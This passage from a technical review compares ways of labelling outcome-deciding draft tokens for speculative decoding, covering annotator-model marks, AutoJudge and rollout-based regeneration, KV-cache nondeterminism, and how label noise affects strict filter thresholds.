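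GPT-4o had high recall because it marked so much. It made 298 marks on the texts with shorter descriptions, while the two groups of people made 144 and 161. The other models marked less. Gemma 3 made 93 marks, and o3-mini made very few, although those were accurate. When Schmidtová and colleagues told the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct text, the models marked more errors.

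The human marks were a poor standard. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and experts found no actual error in 32 of the 60 marks they reviewed. A model that reproduced these marks perfectly would be wrong about half the time. Neither study shows how well the same models would mark errors in arithmetic, where there is less room for disagreement.

### Naming the first wrong token

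Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, made the comparison with human judgement that is closest to labelling tokens for a filter. To explain why a model prefers a wrong token to a better one, they first had to find the wrong token. They collected failures from small Qwen3 models working on mathematics, programming, instruction following and agent tasks. Four much stronger models (GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each read the failed answer and named the first wrong token.

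The prompt included a copy of the answer with a number after every token, so that a model could identify a token by its number even if the same text appeared more than once. When at least two of the four models agreed, people checked their choice. The table gives percentages for three of the benchmarks.

| | MATH | EvalPlus (programming) | IFEval (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 1.2 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
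| At least two models chose the same token | 56.0 | 57.4 | 74.3 |
| At least two models chose tokens within three places of each other | 88.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| People approved, where models chose the same token | 78.6 | 80.0 | 96.4 |
| People approved, where models were within three places | 86.4 | 97.3 | 90.1 |

The agreement is far above chance, but 88% isn't the accuracy of any one model, because agreement between any two of the four was enough. Multiplying the MATH figures gives a better estimate of the procedure's yield. For roughly 76% of failures, two models and a human checker accept a location to within three tokens. The share drops to about 44% if the two models must choose exactly the same token. The checkers also saw the models' choice before giving their verdict, and approving a plausible choice is easier than arriving at it independently.

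Accuracy to within three tokens either way is very good for finding the general area of a mistake, but less good for a token filter. In "2 * 3 = 6", the multiplication sign is three tokens from the answer, and a label on one means something quite different from a label on the other.

### Whether the marked error changes the answer

An agreement score counts every disagreement equally, however much harm it does. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to this in educational research, where a label one grade off usually distorts later analysis less than a label several grades off. The objection is stronger for decoding, where missing a token that changes the outcome does far more harm than a false alarm. A model could agree closely with human readers and still be poor at identifying which tokens change the outcome.

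Many errors that experts agree on don't make the final answer wrong. Zheng and colleagues also had annotators read solutions with correct final answers, and the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A model that agreed perfectly with the experts would mark all of these steps. Sun and colleagues used only solutions with wrong final answers, but these can also contain harmless errors alongside the one that caused the wrong answer.

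How often a solution recovers from an error depends heavily on the model writing it. Theron had Claude locate the first error in 2,017 solutions by four small models, each to a problem that the model solved on some attempts but not others. Of these solutions, 231 (11%) still reached the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B recovered in 17% of its flawed solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%.

The words after an error can also affect whether the model corrects it. The models in this study had to state their confidence after every step, and they nearly always wrote something close to 100%, even after a mistake. Theron cut the solutions off at the first error, set the stated confidence to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The models corrected the same errors more often with the 10% figure, by 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model.

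When Theron put the low confidence figure after correct steps, the share of problems solved also fell, by as much as 23 points. Someone reading for mathematical errors would have no reason to mark a modest statement of confidence after a correct step, even though it changed the outcome of many solutions.

Tan and colleagues came close to testing marks against outcomes directly. After the models and the human checkers had settled on the first wrong token, they looked for a replacement that would put the answer back on course. They tried the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that point, then the top ten from a larger model of the same family, and then candidates chosen by hand. They found no such replacement for 38% of the MATH failures, 37% of the programming failures and 67% of the instruction-following failures.

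Some of those marks may still be correct. Most of the failing models were tiny, some with only 0.6 billion parameters, and a model that weak may well make another mistake after someone corrects its first one. A stronger model continuing from the same corrected token would presumably reach the right answer more often. The result shows that readers can agree on where an answer first goes wrong even when the token they mark doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

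The gap was widest for agents. Tan and colleagues took 300 failures by a 4-billion-parameter model on GAIA2, where an agent uses simulated apps for messages, calendars and files to carry out a request. The annotators were told to find the first token that committed the agent to a course that "makes the user request unachievable", so they had to predict an outcome by reading. The procedure settled on such a token in all but 5% of the failures, but in 68% of the failures no replacement for the token led to a recovery. Strong models can nearly always identify a plausible point where an agent's run went wrong, but changing one token there usually wasn't enough to save the run.

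### Two annotated solutions, token by token

Sun and colleagues show two of the 2,000 solutions that Qwen3-Max marked for them. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. He writes four letters, or 12 pages, a week, so the right answer is 624 pages over 52 weeks. The draft model wrote that he writes "2 * 3 = 6 pages per week" and got an answer of 312. Qwen3-Max marked that whole phrase, including the full stop.

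The multiplication is right, since James does write six pages each time he sits down to write, but the solution gets the period wrong. Strictly, the false part is "per week", or just "week". But a different token may have decided the outcome. If the draft model had written "2" instead of "3", it would have been counting letters, as the reference solution does. If it had written another multiplication sign instead of the equals sign, it could have gone on to "2 * 3 * 2 = 12". Only regenerating the rest of the solution from each of these points would show which replacements lead to 624.

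The mark is in the right place and probably covers the token that matters, but it covers nine words, numbers and signs, including harmless ones such as "pages". Qwen3-Max did not mark the later "6 * 52 = 312", which is sensible, since that calculation only carries the mistake forward.

The other solution is messier. Jesse and Mia each have a week to run 30 miles. Jesse averages two-thirds of a mile a day for three days, then runs 10 miles on the fourth. Mia averages three miles a day for those four days. Each has run 12 miles and has 18 left, so both must average six miles a day over the last three days. The draft model answered 6.33. Qwen3-Max marked seven spans, listed here in order.

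| Marked text | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "8 + 10 = 18 miles" (Jesse's total) | Three times two-thirds is 2, not 8. The addition is right. |
| "10 miles" (Mia's fourth day) | This is Jesse's distance. Mia's average is three miles. |
| "19 miles" (Mia's total) | Nothing new. It follows from the 10. |
| "18 miles" | A repeat of Jesse's total |
| "18 / 3 = 6 miles" | The division is right, but it uses the miles Jesse has already run. |
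| "19 miles" | A repeat of Mia's total |
| "19 / 3 = 6.33 miles" | The same misuse of the miles already run |

The marks cover 26 words, numbers and signs. Only two, the 8 and Mia's 10, introduce wrong numbers into the solution. The three marked totals that follow carry those numbers forward or repeat them. The "6 miles" in the fifth span happens to be the right value for Jesse.

Qwen3-Max left most of the solution's worst mistake unmarked. To find what each runner must average over the last three days, the solution divides the distance run in the first four days by three, without first subtracting that distance from 30. Qwen3-Max marked the numbers in these divisions but not the words that say which distance to divide, even though the reference solution it was given does subtract from 30. Correcting the 8 and Mia's 10 but not the method would make both totals 12 and the answer four miles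 a day, which is still wrong. Correcting only the method wouldn't be enough either, because the totals would still be 18 and 19. The solution also gives Mia's figure alone as its final answer, when the question asks for the average of the two runners' figures, and Qwen3-Max left that unmarked too.

Two solutions are too few to show how often Qwen3-Max marks too much, repeats itself or misses the main error, and Sun and colleagues give no rate for any of these. Their explanation for the labels' weakness is that the model may mark tokens that look suspicious but don't decide the final answer. This fits the running problem fairly well. It fits the problem about letters less well, because the marked phrase there does contain the error, and the label's flaw is that it also covers harmless text.

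## Labelling tokens by regenerating the answer

Counterfactual labels come from swapping a token, regenerating the rest and comparing the final answers. Testing every token against every alternative would take far too long, so AutoJudge, a search designed by Garipov and colleagues, tests only mismatches, the only positions where a token filter is needed.

### The AutoJudge search

The search takes a problem, a draft model and a target model, and works from left to right:

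1. The target model writes a full solution, and a script extracts the final answer.
2. The draft model reads that solution in one pass, which gives the token it would have written at each position. Wherever its choice differs from the target model's token, there is a mismatch.
3. At the earliest mismatch, the program puts in the draft model's token and removes everything after it.
4. The target model writes the rest of the solution from there.
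5. If the final answer is equivalent to the original one, the program labels the mismatch unimportant and keeps both the swap and the new continuation. The draft model then reads the new text, because the later mismatches may have changed.
6. If the final answer is different, the program labels the mismatch important and restores the text as it was before the swap.
7. The program moves on to the next mismatch to the right, and stops when none are left.

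The search treats equivalent answers as the same, such as 1.5 and 3/2, or two programs that use different variable names but give the same test results.

In an invented run on the $20 shirt problem, where the price goes down 10% and then up 10%, the target model writes, "10% of 20 is 2. The price falls to $18. 10% of 18 is 1.80. The price rises to $19.80." The search makes four tests.

| Target's token | Draft's token | What the target model writes next | Final answer | Result |
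|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" in "is 2" | "3" | "No, it is 2. The price falls to $18…" | $19.80 | Unimportant, keep "3" |
| "No" | "So" | "the price falls to $17…" | $18.70 | Important, restore "No" |
| "falls" | "drops" | "to $18. 10% of 18 is 1.80…" | $19.80 | Unimportant, keep "drops" |
| "18" in "10% of 18" | "20" | "is 2. The price rises to $20." | $20 | Important, restore "18" |

The second mismatch was not in the original solution. It appeared because the target model began its correction with "No", where the draft model would have continued with "So".

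The search labels the false "3" unimportant, although a careful reader would mark it first. The labels are safe for decoding only when used together. Labelling the "3" unimportant is fine as long as the filter also rejects "So", because the target model then writes "No" and corrects the mistake.

In a real example from Garipov and colleagues, Adlai has two dogs and a chicken, and the question is how many legs the animals have in all. The draft model's choice differs from the solution's token in five places. The search labelled four of these mismatches unimportant: "total" instead of "legs", "times" instead of a multiplication sign, "Adding" instead of "Now", and "of" instead of "together". It labelled the fifth important, and that one would have given each dog 2 legs instead of 4. Here a reader would probably have chosen the same token.

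### Why the search keeps harmless swaps

A simpler search would test each draft token alone, always starting from the target model's original solution. These tests would be independent, so they could all run in parallel. Using this test, Garipov and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of tokens changed the answer. They write that the full search found substantially more with the same two models, but give no figure for that pair.

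The figure is so low because the target model writes everything after the swap and can correct an error the swap introduces. In real decoding, the filter may then accept more draft tokens, including ones that prevent the correction. In the shirt problem, the simpler search would label "3" harmless and never test "So", because the original solution doesn't contain the "No" that "So" would replace. A filter trained on those labels could accept both tokens, leading to an answer of $18.70.

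Keeping the swaps also guarantees that the search labels at least one token important when the two models disagree about the answer. The search keeps a swap only if the text still ends in the target model's answer. If it kept every swap, the finished text would consist entirely of the draft model's choices and end in the draft model's answer, so it must reject at least one. The simpler search may find no important tokens in such a case.

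Ideally, the search would find the smallest set of target-model tokens that still leads to an equivalent answer. Each swap changes all the text after it, so an exact solution would require exploring a tree of combinations. AutoJudge makes a single pass without revisiting earlier decisions, so its labels depend on the order of the tests. If two draft tokens are harmless separately but change the answer together, the search keeps the first and labels the second important, though rejecting the first instead might have worked equally well.

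Garipov and colleagues also considered starting from the draft model's solution and putting in target-model tokens until the answer was correct. They started from the target model's solution instead because a search that never backtracks can simplify a correct solution more easily than it can repair a wrong one.

### What the labels record

An "important" label means that the answer changed, possibly for the better. The search compares each new answer with the target model's original answer, not with the correct one. If the original answer was wrong, a draft token that leads to the right answer is labelled "important", and the filter learns to reject it. This can't be very rare with a small target model, since Llama 3.1 8B gets about one in six GSM8K test problems wrong. Comparing with the original answer is defensible for decoding, which aims to preserve the target model's behaviour, but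 it makes the labels a poor record of errors.

The labels are also specific to one pair of models, because a different draft model would produce different mismatches and a stronger target model would recover from more of them.

On about 7,470 GSM8K training problems, the search produced roughly 130,000 mismatches, or 17 per problem. Of these, 20% changed the answer, which is three or four per problem. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Garipov and colleagues had no separate training set, so they trained on four-fifths of the 880 tasks at a time. This gave about 27,000 mismatches.

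The lower rate of important tokens on programming tasks, about 5%, may understate how often draft tokens introduce bugs. If a program already fails its tests, a swap that adds another bug may leave the result unchanged, and the search will then label it unimportant. The low rate also leaves few examples of important tokens, about 1,350 out of 27,000, compared with about 26,000 on GSM8K.

### Measuring the chance of success

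AutoJudge bases each label on a single continuation. Other methods generate many continuations, or rollouts, and measure how a token changes the share that succeed. An early one was the Phi-4 team's pivotal token search, which takes a complete solution and estimates the chance of success at the beginning and end of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ enough, it splits the stretch and repeats this on each part, down to single tokens. This avoids testing every token, but the search misses a drop and a recovery that cancel out within the same stretch. It also examines text from only one model, so it doesn't by itself show whether a particular draft token is safe.

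Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Reject Only Critical Tokens*, used rollouts to label draft tokens for speculative decoding. They call a draft token a pivot if it lowers the target model's chance of success. Whenever the standard check would reject a draft token, their program has the target model write several rollouts from the text before the token, and several more with the token added. It labels the token a pivot if

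U_cand < α × U_base

where U_base is the share of correct rollouts without the draft token, U_cand is the share with it, and α is 0.8. If 90% of the rollouts succeed without the token, it counts as a pivot when fewer than 72% succeed with it. A token that improves the chance of success is never a pivot under this rule, whereas AutoJudge may label it important. As in AutoJudge, the program keeps the tokens it judges harmless and continues from the new text.

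The rule needs a margin because both shares are estimates. Even with the margin, the program can label a token a pivot by chance. If the true success rate is 90% with or without the draft token, and the program generates ten rollouts for each, it would still label the token a pivot about 5% of the time. Ziashahabi and colleagues don't state how many rollouts they used, so the actual rate of such mistaken labels is unknown.

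The margin also lets losses build up. The program measures each draft token against the current text, including the draft tokens it has already kept. Three tokens that each cut the success rate by 15% would all count as harmless, but together they would take it from 90% to 55%. AutoJudge doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it compares every new answer with the original one. Ziashahabi and colleagues prove that a filter that catches every pivot preserves the target model's success rate, but the proof assumes that the other tokens do no damage, and their labelling rule allows some.

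If the target model never solves a problem, U_base is zero and no token can count as a pivot. Every mismatch on that problem is therefore labelled harmless, even if it damages the reasoning.

A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. So when a token passes the rollout test, the program picks the correct rollout of median length and asks a Gemini Flash model whether its reasoning is sound. If the model finds a flaw, the program relabels the token a pivot. The check never relabels a pivot as harmless, so a mistake by the Gemini model can only make the filter too cautious.

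It could make the filter much too cautious, though. The prompt treats any self-correction or unnecessary step as a flaw, such as preheating the oven in a problem about cups of flour. The Gemini model judges the whole solution rather than the token, so a token may be labelled a pivot because of a flaw elsewhere. In the shirt problem, "10% of 20 is 3. No, it is 2" would make "3" a pivot, and the harmless "drops" two sentences later might become one too.

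With Qwen3-0.6B drafting for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K training problems, the method produced 32,619 labels, of which 3,657 (11%) were pivots. Ziashahabi and colleagues don't report how many of those came from the Gemini check. AutoJudge's 20% isn't directly comparable because AutoJudge used different models and a different definition.

They then trained a small classifier on the labels and tested it at several thresholds. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, speed relative to running the target model alone. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and MBPP is a set of basic programming tasks.

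| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speculative decoding | 94 (1.57×) | 73 (1.69×) | 70 (1.46×) |
| Pivot filter, cautious | 93.7 (1.95×) | 69.6 (1.95×) | 68.3 (1.71×) |
| Pivot filter, permissive | 93 (2.46×) | 57 (2.51×) | 64.7 (2.25×) |

On GSM8K the filter was much faster with almost no loss of accuracy, but on AIME the permissive setting lost 16 points. All the labels came from grade-school problems, with the target model's long reasoning mode switched off to limit compute, while the tests had it switched on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the AIME losses came from unsuitable labels or from harder problems that leave less room for error.

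Some variants generate only a short continuation after the token. R2R, a method from Sun and colleagues, generates short continuations from both tokens and has a verifier compare their meaning. Like the meaning test that Yoon and colleagues use, it doesn't need a checkable answer, but a short continuation may end before an error becomes apparent.

### Labels that change from run to run

When a model samples its tokens, a label can depend on chance. If the target model solves a problem on 90% of its attempts, it will get a different answer about 10% of the time even after a harmless swap. A GSM8K problem has about 14 harmless mismatches, so this method would label one or two of them important by chance.

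Those false alarms only reduce speed. It is worse when a token that changes the outcome passes as harmless because its one continuation happened to recover. The search then leaves that token in the text, and all later tests continue from it.

Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of labelling and report that "only 25.4% of tokens maintain consistent criticality across four trials". The percentage is probably a share of the tokens labelled critical at least once, so it probably doesn't mean that three-quarters of all labels changed. Their chart's caption refers to "consistently critical tokens (Level 4)", which most likely means tokens labelled critical in all four trials. The percentage is unlikely to be a share of all mismatches, because a single AutoJudge run on GSM8K labels only about 20% of mismatches important, and fewer still should get that label four times in a row. They don't state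 the denominator, which pair of models they used or whether they sampled.

Four out of four is also a strict standard. A token that changes the answer in 70% of runs will do so in four consecutive runs only 24% of the time, while a token that changes the answer in 10% of runs has a 34% chance of being labelled critical at least once in four runs. So 25.4% is compatible with fairly informative labels, but a single run can't distinguish the tokens that usually decide the answer from those that rarely do.

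Garipov and colleagues describe their search for greedy decoding and extend it to sampling by fixing the random seed and using the Gumbel-max trick. The trick adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. In AutoJudge, the random numbers are a fixed function of the seed, the prompt and the text so far, so the same text should always lead to the same next token.

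Computing the random numbers from a seed and the text so far makes the search repeatable, but the labels still depend partly on chance. Replacing "falls" with "drops" changes the random numbers at every later position, so the continuation is in effect a fresh sample, and another seed might reverse the label.

### Noise from feeding the text back in

Even with a fixed seed or greedy decoding, a model can generate different answers from the same text. As it writes, the model stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. To test a swap, a program usually feeds the earlier text back into the model, which recomputes them. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on whether the model processes tokens one at a time or as a block, and on which other requests it is handling. When two tokens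 nearly tie, this small difference can change which one the model chooses.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how often this changes a token's apparent effect. Three small models wrote solutions to GSM8K problems. Matteson chose positions where the two most probable tokens had similar probabilities, then generated continuations from the token the model had written and from its best alternative. The token's estimated effect is the difference between the two success rates, which can be positive, zero or negative.

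Matteson estimated each effect three times with the same random seeds. The first two passes continued from the results already in the cache. For the third, Matteson cleared the cache and fed the text back in. The table shows how often the effect's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass. It counts only positions where at least one pass found an effect.

| Model | Continuations per token | Changed on a repeat from the cache (%) | Changed after re-feeding (%) |
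|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 10.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 23.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1, greedy | 13.8 | 40.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 4 | 9.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8 | 48.6 |

Re-feeding produced 14 to 28 percentage points more disagreement than a plain repeat did. The counting method inflates this difference somewhat, because it can include positions where an effect appeared only after re-feeding. When Matteson counted only positions with an effect in the first pass, the difference was 7 to 21 points.

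Most of the changes were between no effect and a small effect. After re-feeding, at most 6.2% of cases were complete reversals, where a helpful token became harmful or vice versa. The errors showed no clear tendency in either direction, so they should have little effect on averages over many tokens.

AutoJudge, however, doesn't average. Its label depends on whether a swap has any effect, so a change between zero and a small effect can turn "unimportant" into "important". The greedy row, with one continuation for each token, is closest to AutoJudge's procedure, and 40.2% of its effects changed after re-feeding. This isn't AutoJudge's error rate, because Matteson didn't test its labels, chose positions where the model was nearly undecided, and left out those where no pass found an effect, which are probably the majority. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a single greedy continuation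 when the model is nearly undecided.

Garipov and colleagues found the same numerical problem. At the reduced precision they used for most experiments, a model's hidden states differed by up to 10% depending on whether it processed the text token by token or all at once. They also ran standard speculative decoding with greedy choices on 132 GSM8K problems in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Accuracy varied between 93.9% and 95.4% when they changed only the number of tokens drafted at a time, though in theory it shouldn't have changed. Running the search through an outside provider adds more variation, because the returned text may split into different tokens when it is tokenized again.

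More continuations help if the labelling rule also has a margin. In the table, going from 4 to 16 continuations didn't reduce the changes, perhaps because a finer estimate is less often exactly zero. But Matteson also compared selections limited to tokens with an effect of at least 0.5, as a researcher looking for critical tokens might make. With 4 continuations, 68% of the tokens chosen either from the cache or after re-feeding were chosen both ways. With 16, the share was 90%, though that run covered only ten problems. When both selections came from the cache, the shares were 84% with 4 continuations and 96% with 16.

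vLLM has an optional mode, based on work by Thinking Machines Lab, that prevents rounding from varying between runs by keeping the order of additions the same however requests are grouped. Matteson repeated the experiment in this mode on ten problems, and all three passes gave identical results at all 395 positions. The mode is slower, and although it makes the results repeatable, the label still depends on rounding when two tokens nearly tie.

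As a control, AutoJudge could feed the text back in with the target model's own token still in place, which would take little compute. If the answer changes even then, a change after swapping in the draft token is not evidence against that token.

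## Training a token filter, and what wrong labels do to a strict threshold

Like the labels from regeneration, an annotator model's marks are used to train a small classifier that scores draft tokens. Sun and colleagues trained a filter on Qwen3-Max's marks using the method of Garipov and colleagues. How much a wrong label matters depends on how strict the filter has to be and on whether the labeling errors follow a pattern.

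### What the filter reads

The filter in AutoJudge is a logistic regression. It takes the hidden states for a draft token, a list of thousands of numbers *h*, multiplies each number by a learned weight *w*, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *c*))

Training also fits the constant *c*. The score estimates the probability that the token changes the final answer. The algorithm runs the filter only when the normal check would reject a token. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm keeps the token and goes on to the next one; otherwise, it rejects the token.

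The filter could read either the hidden state that predicted the token, computed from the text before it, or the state that encodes the token, computed after the model reads it. Garipov and colleagues compared the two on held-out GSM8K problems, and the filter was substantially more accurate when it read the encoding state.

The shirt problem suggests why. After "10% of 20 is", the target model's predicting state is the same whether the draft model writes "2" or "3" next. A filter that reads this state could learn that an important number comes next, but not which number the draft model wrote. The encoding state differs between "2" and "3". It can also carry signs that the model has detected a mistake, as Bachmann and colleagues saw when Llama 405B retracted its claim about Berlin. The draft model's predicting state determines which token it rates most likely, but the filter would then have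 to infer from the two models' predictions whether that token was wrong.

Adding the encoding of the target model's token improved accuracy slightly, but Garipov and colleagues left it out. That token is available only after the target model has finished checking the block, so encoding it would take a second pass of that model.

They also compared hidden states from the two models, using AUC, the probability that a filter scores a random outcome-changing token above a random harmless one. The target model's states worked much better than the draft model's. Adding the draft model's states to the target model's raised AUC by less than one percentage point, so their vLLM version uses only the target model's states.

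Dropping the draft model's states also helps with the rounding differences between generating a text token by token and processing it in parallel. During the search for labels, the target model generates the text and the draft model processes it, but these roles are reversed during decoding, so the filter trains on inputs unlike those it receives in use. Garipov and colleagues suggest recomputing the target model's states in one parallel pass before training.

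More complex classifiers didn't beat logistic regression. A small neural network did about as well, and a random forest overfitted the training data, though Garipov and colleagues expect that complex models could match or beat logistic regression with much more data. Bachmann and colleagues also chose a linear filter after trying larger ones. Their filter has 16,400 weights and took under an hour and a half to train on 30,000 tokens.

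### A threshold for rare and costly mistakes

Garipov and colleagues aim for a recall of at least 90%, which requires a low threshold. In their GSM8K speed tests with ordinary draft models, the thresholds ranged from 0.005 to 0.28. At 0.05, the filter rejects any token whose predicted chance of changing the answer is above 5%. That makes sense if missing a token that changes the answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, since the best threshold *t* then satisfies (1 − *t*) / *t* = 19.

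Bachmann and colleagues keep their threshold at 0.5 but give wrong tokens more weight in training, which has a similar effect to lowering the threshold. If each wrong token counted 19 times, the filter would assign an error probability of 0.5 to a token that an unweighted filter would put at roughly 0.05.

The earlier example of 1,000 mismatches, 200 of them harmful because they change the outcome, can show what a strict threshold requires. One filter catches 90% of the harmful tokens and wrongly rejects 30% of the harmless ones. Another, perhaps trained on worse labels, also wrongly rejects 30% of the harmless tokens but catches only 80% of the harmful ones. All these figures are illustrative except the 20% share of harmful tokens.

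| | Filter that catches 90% | Filter that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tokens rejected | 180 | 160 |
| Harmful tokens accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless tokens rejected | 240 | 240 |
| Harmless tokens accepted | 560 | 560 |
| All tokens accepted | 580 | 600 |

The weaker filter accepts about 3% more tokens and twice as many harmful ones.

Even 90% recall may not be enough. A GSM8K solution has about 17 mismatches, of which 3.4 on average are harmful. If the filter's misses were independent, at least one harmful mismatch would get through in 30% of solutions at 90% recall, and in 53% at 80%. Keeping that share to 5% would require about 98.5% recall. In practice, filters lose far less than 30 points of accuracy, so either many of the missed tokens do no lasting damage or the stricter settings catch well over 90% of the harmful ones.

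Going from 90% to 98.5% in the example means catching 17 of the last 20 harmful tokens. These 20 have the lowest scores of the harmful tokens, and hundreds of harmless tokens have similar scores. A strict filter needs labels that help separate the two groups in this range, which good average accuracy over all tokens doesn't guarantee.

### Labels that are wrong at random

The simplest model of label noise, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, flips every label with the same probability. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied class-conditional noise, where the probability of a flip depends only on the example's true class.

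For a token filter, let *a* be the share of harmful tokens that get the label "harmless", and *b* the share of harmless tokens that get the label "harmful". Take all the tokens whose true probability of being harmful is *s*. A token in this group gets the label "harmful" either because it is harmful and its label is right, which has probability *s*(1 − *a*), or because it is harmless and its label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *s*)*b*. With enough data, the filter therefore learns the score

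*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*s* + *b*

As long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, this score increases linearly with *s*. Tokens that are more likely to be harmful still score higher, so only the threshold has to change. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, a true probability of 0.05 becomes a score of 0.13, so the threshold should move from 0.05 to 0.13. If it stayed at 0.05, the filter would reject every mismatch, because no score falls below 0.10. If *b* were 0 and *a* were still 0.3, a threshold of 0.05 would be slightly too lenient and would let through tokens with a true probability of up to 0.071.

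Natarajan and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its threshold. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this theory to gamma-ray astronomy, points out that the two classifiers have the same ROC curve. For a token filter, that curve plots the share of harmful tokens it catches against the share of harmless tokens it wrongly rejects, across all thresholds.

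Choosing the threshold by recall, as Garipov and colleagues do, is safe under this kind of noise, even if the labels used to measure recall are noisy too. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, the 1,000 mismatches include 220 labelled "harmful", of which 140 really are harmful and 80 are not. The better filter in the table catches 90% of the 140 and 30% of the 80, or 150 in all. Its measured recall is therefore 68%, though its true recall is 90%. Wrong labels can only lower measured recall towards the false-alarm rate, so a filter that reaches 90% on noisy labels catches at least 90% of the harmful tokens. It flags more tokens than necessary, which slows decoding but doesn't reduce accuracy.

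Random noise raises the amount of data needed. Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee for one of their methods that weakens in proportion to 1 / (1 − *a* − *b*) and tightens with the square root of the number of examples. At the rates above, the same guarantee would require about 2.8 times as many labels. On one artificial data set, their methods still classified over 88% of examples correctly when 40% of the training labels were wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), by the same team, extends the work to settings where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as in decoding.

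### Labels that are wrong about particular tokens

An annotator that marks whatever looks suspicious makes a different kind of mistake, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the token. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan analysed this case, known as instance-dependent noise, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). The learned score for a token *x* is now

(1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))*s*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)

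In the formula, *a* and *b* now vary from token to token, so two tokens can change places in the ranking. The table gives an invented example. In the third column, labels flip at the fixed rates used above. In the last column, the annotator judges tokens by how odd they look. It marks half of the harmless odd-looking fractions, but only a tenth of the harmful words like "Overall", the opening word that led to a false shortcut in the shirt problem.

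| Draft token | True probability of harm | Score with random flips | Score with marks based on appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drops" in place of "falls" | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| An odd-looking fraction that is usually right | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| "Overall" at the start of a shortcut | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.07 |

With random flips, a threshold of 0.3 rejects "Overall" and keeps the other two tokens. Marks based on appearance put the tokens in the wrong order, so any threshold low enough to reject "Overall" also rejects the fraction.

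In the extreme case, the annotator never marks openings like "Overall", harmful or not. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 for these tokens, so the score is 0 whatever the true probability. More such labels wouldn't help, because they contain no information about which openings are harmful.

This kind of label noise can also make measured recall far too high, whereas random noise makes it too low. If the annotator's marks also serve as the test labels, a filter can catch 90% of the marked tokens and still miss nearly every harmful opening.

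Strict thresholds are vulnerable even to a milder form of the problem. Suppose labels flip equally often in both directions, at a rate *f* that varies between tokens but stays below one half. Menon and colleagues show that a token's true probability is above *t* exactly when its learned score is above

*t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*)

At *t* = 0.5 the second part is zero, so a filter that rejects only tokens that are more likely harmful than not would make the same decisions as with perfect labels, however unevenly the noise is spread. At *t* = 0.05, the right threshold is 0.068 for tokens whose labels flip 2% of the time and 0.23 for those whose labels flip 20% of the time, so no single threshold is right for both. This fits Sun and colleagues' report that the filter trained on Qwen3-Max's labels fell behind in settings where decoding was allowed to lose little accuracy.

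Some token-dependent noise is harmless. Menon and colleagues prove that label noise preserves the ranking if labels are most often wrong where the true probability is near one half and the two flip rates are equal. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases. In one experiment, they flipped labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly those near the dividing line between the two digits. A linear classifier still got 98.7% of the test images right with 16% of the labels flipped, and 94.5% with 30% flipped. An annotator model that only made mistakes on borderline tokens would probably do little harm to a filter, but one that overlooked tokens that clearly decide the answer would do more.

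In principle, someone who knew *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) could reverse the formula and recover the true probabilities. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) notes that arbitrary noise of this kind can't be undone without additional structure. For a token filter, the most direct way to measure the annotator's error rate on each kind of token is to regenerate answers, which the annotator was supposed to make unnecessary.

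### Why unstable labels may still train a better filter

Sun and colleagues found that regenerated labels often change from run to run, and only about a quarter of critical tokens stay consistent. Yet the filter trained on these labels was better in strict settings. The difference between random and systematic mistakes could explain this.

Suppose that swapping in one draft token changes the answer in 70% of runs, and swapping in another changes it in 10%. A label from a single run is unreliable for either token. But a logistic regression in effect averages the labels of many tokens with similar hidden states, and those averages approach 0.7 and 0.1, so it ranks the two tokens correctly. An annotator model's labels may vary much less. But if the model misses "Overall" every time it reads the solution, averaging its labels won't correct the mistake.

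This explanation is an inference. Sun and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Max marks tokens that look suspicious but don't decide the outcome, but they didn't measure how its mistakes are distributed or check whether it marks the same tokens on a second run.

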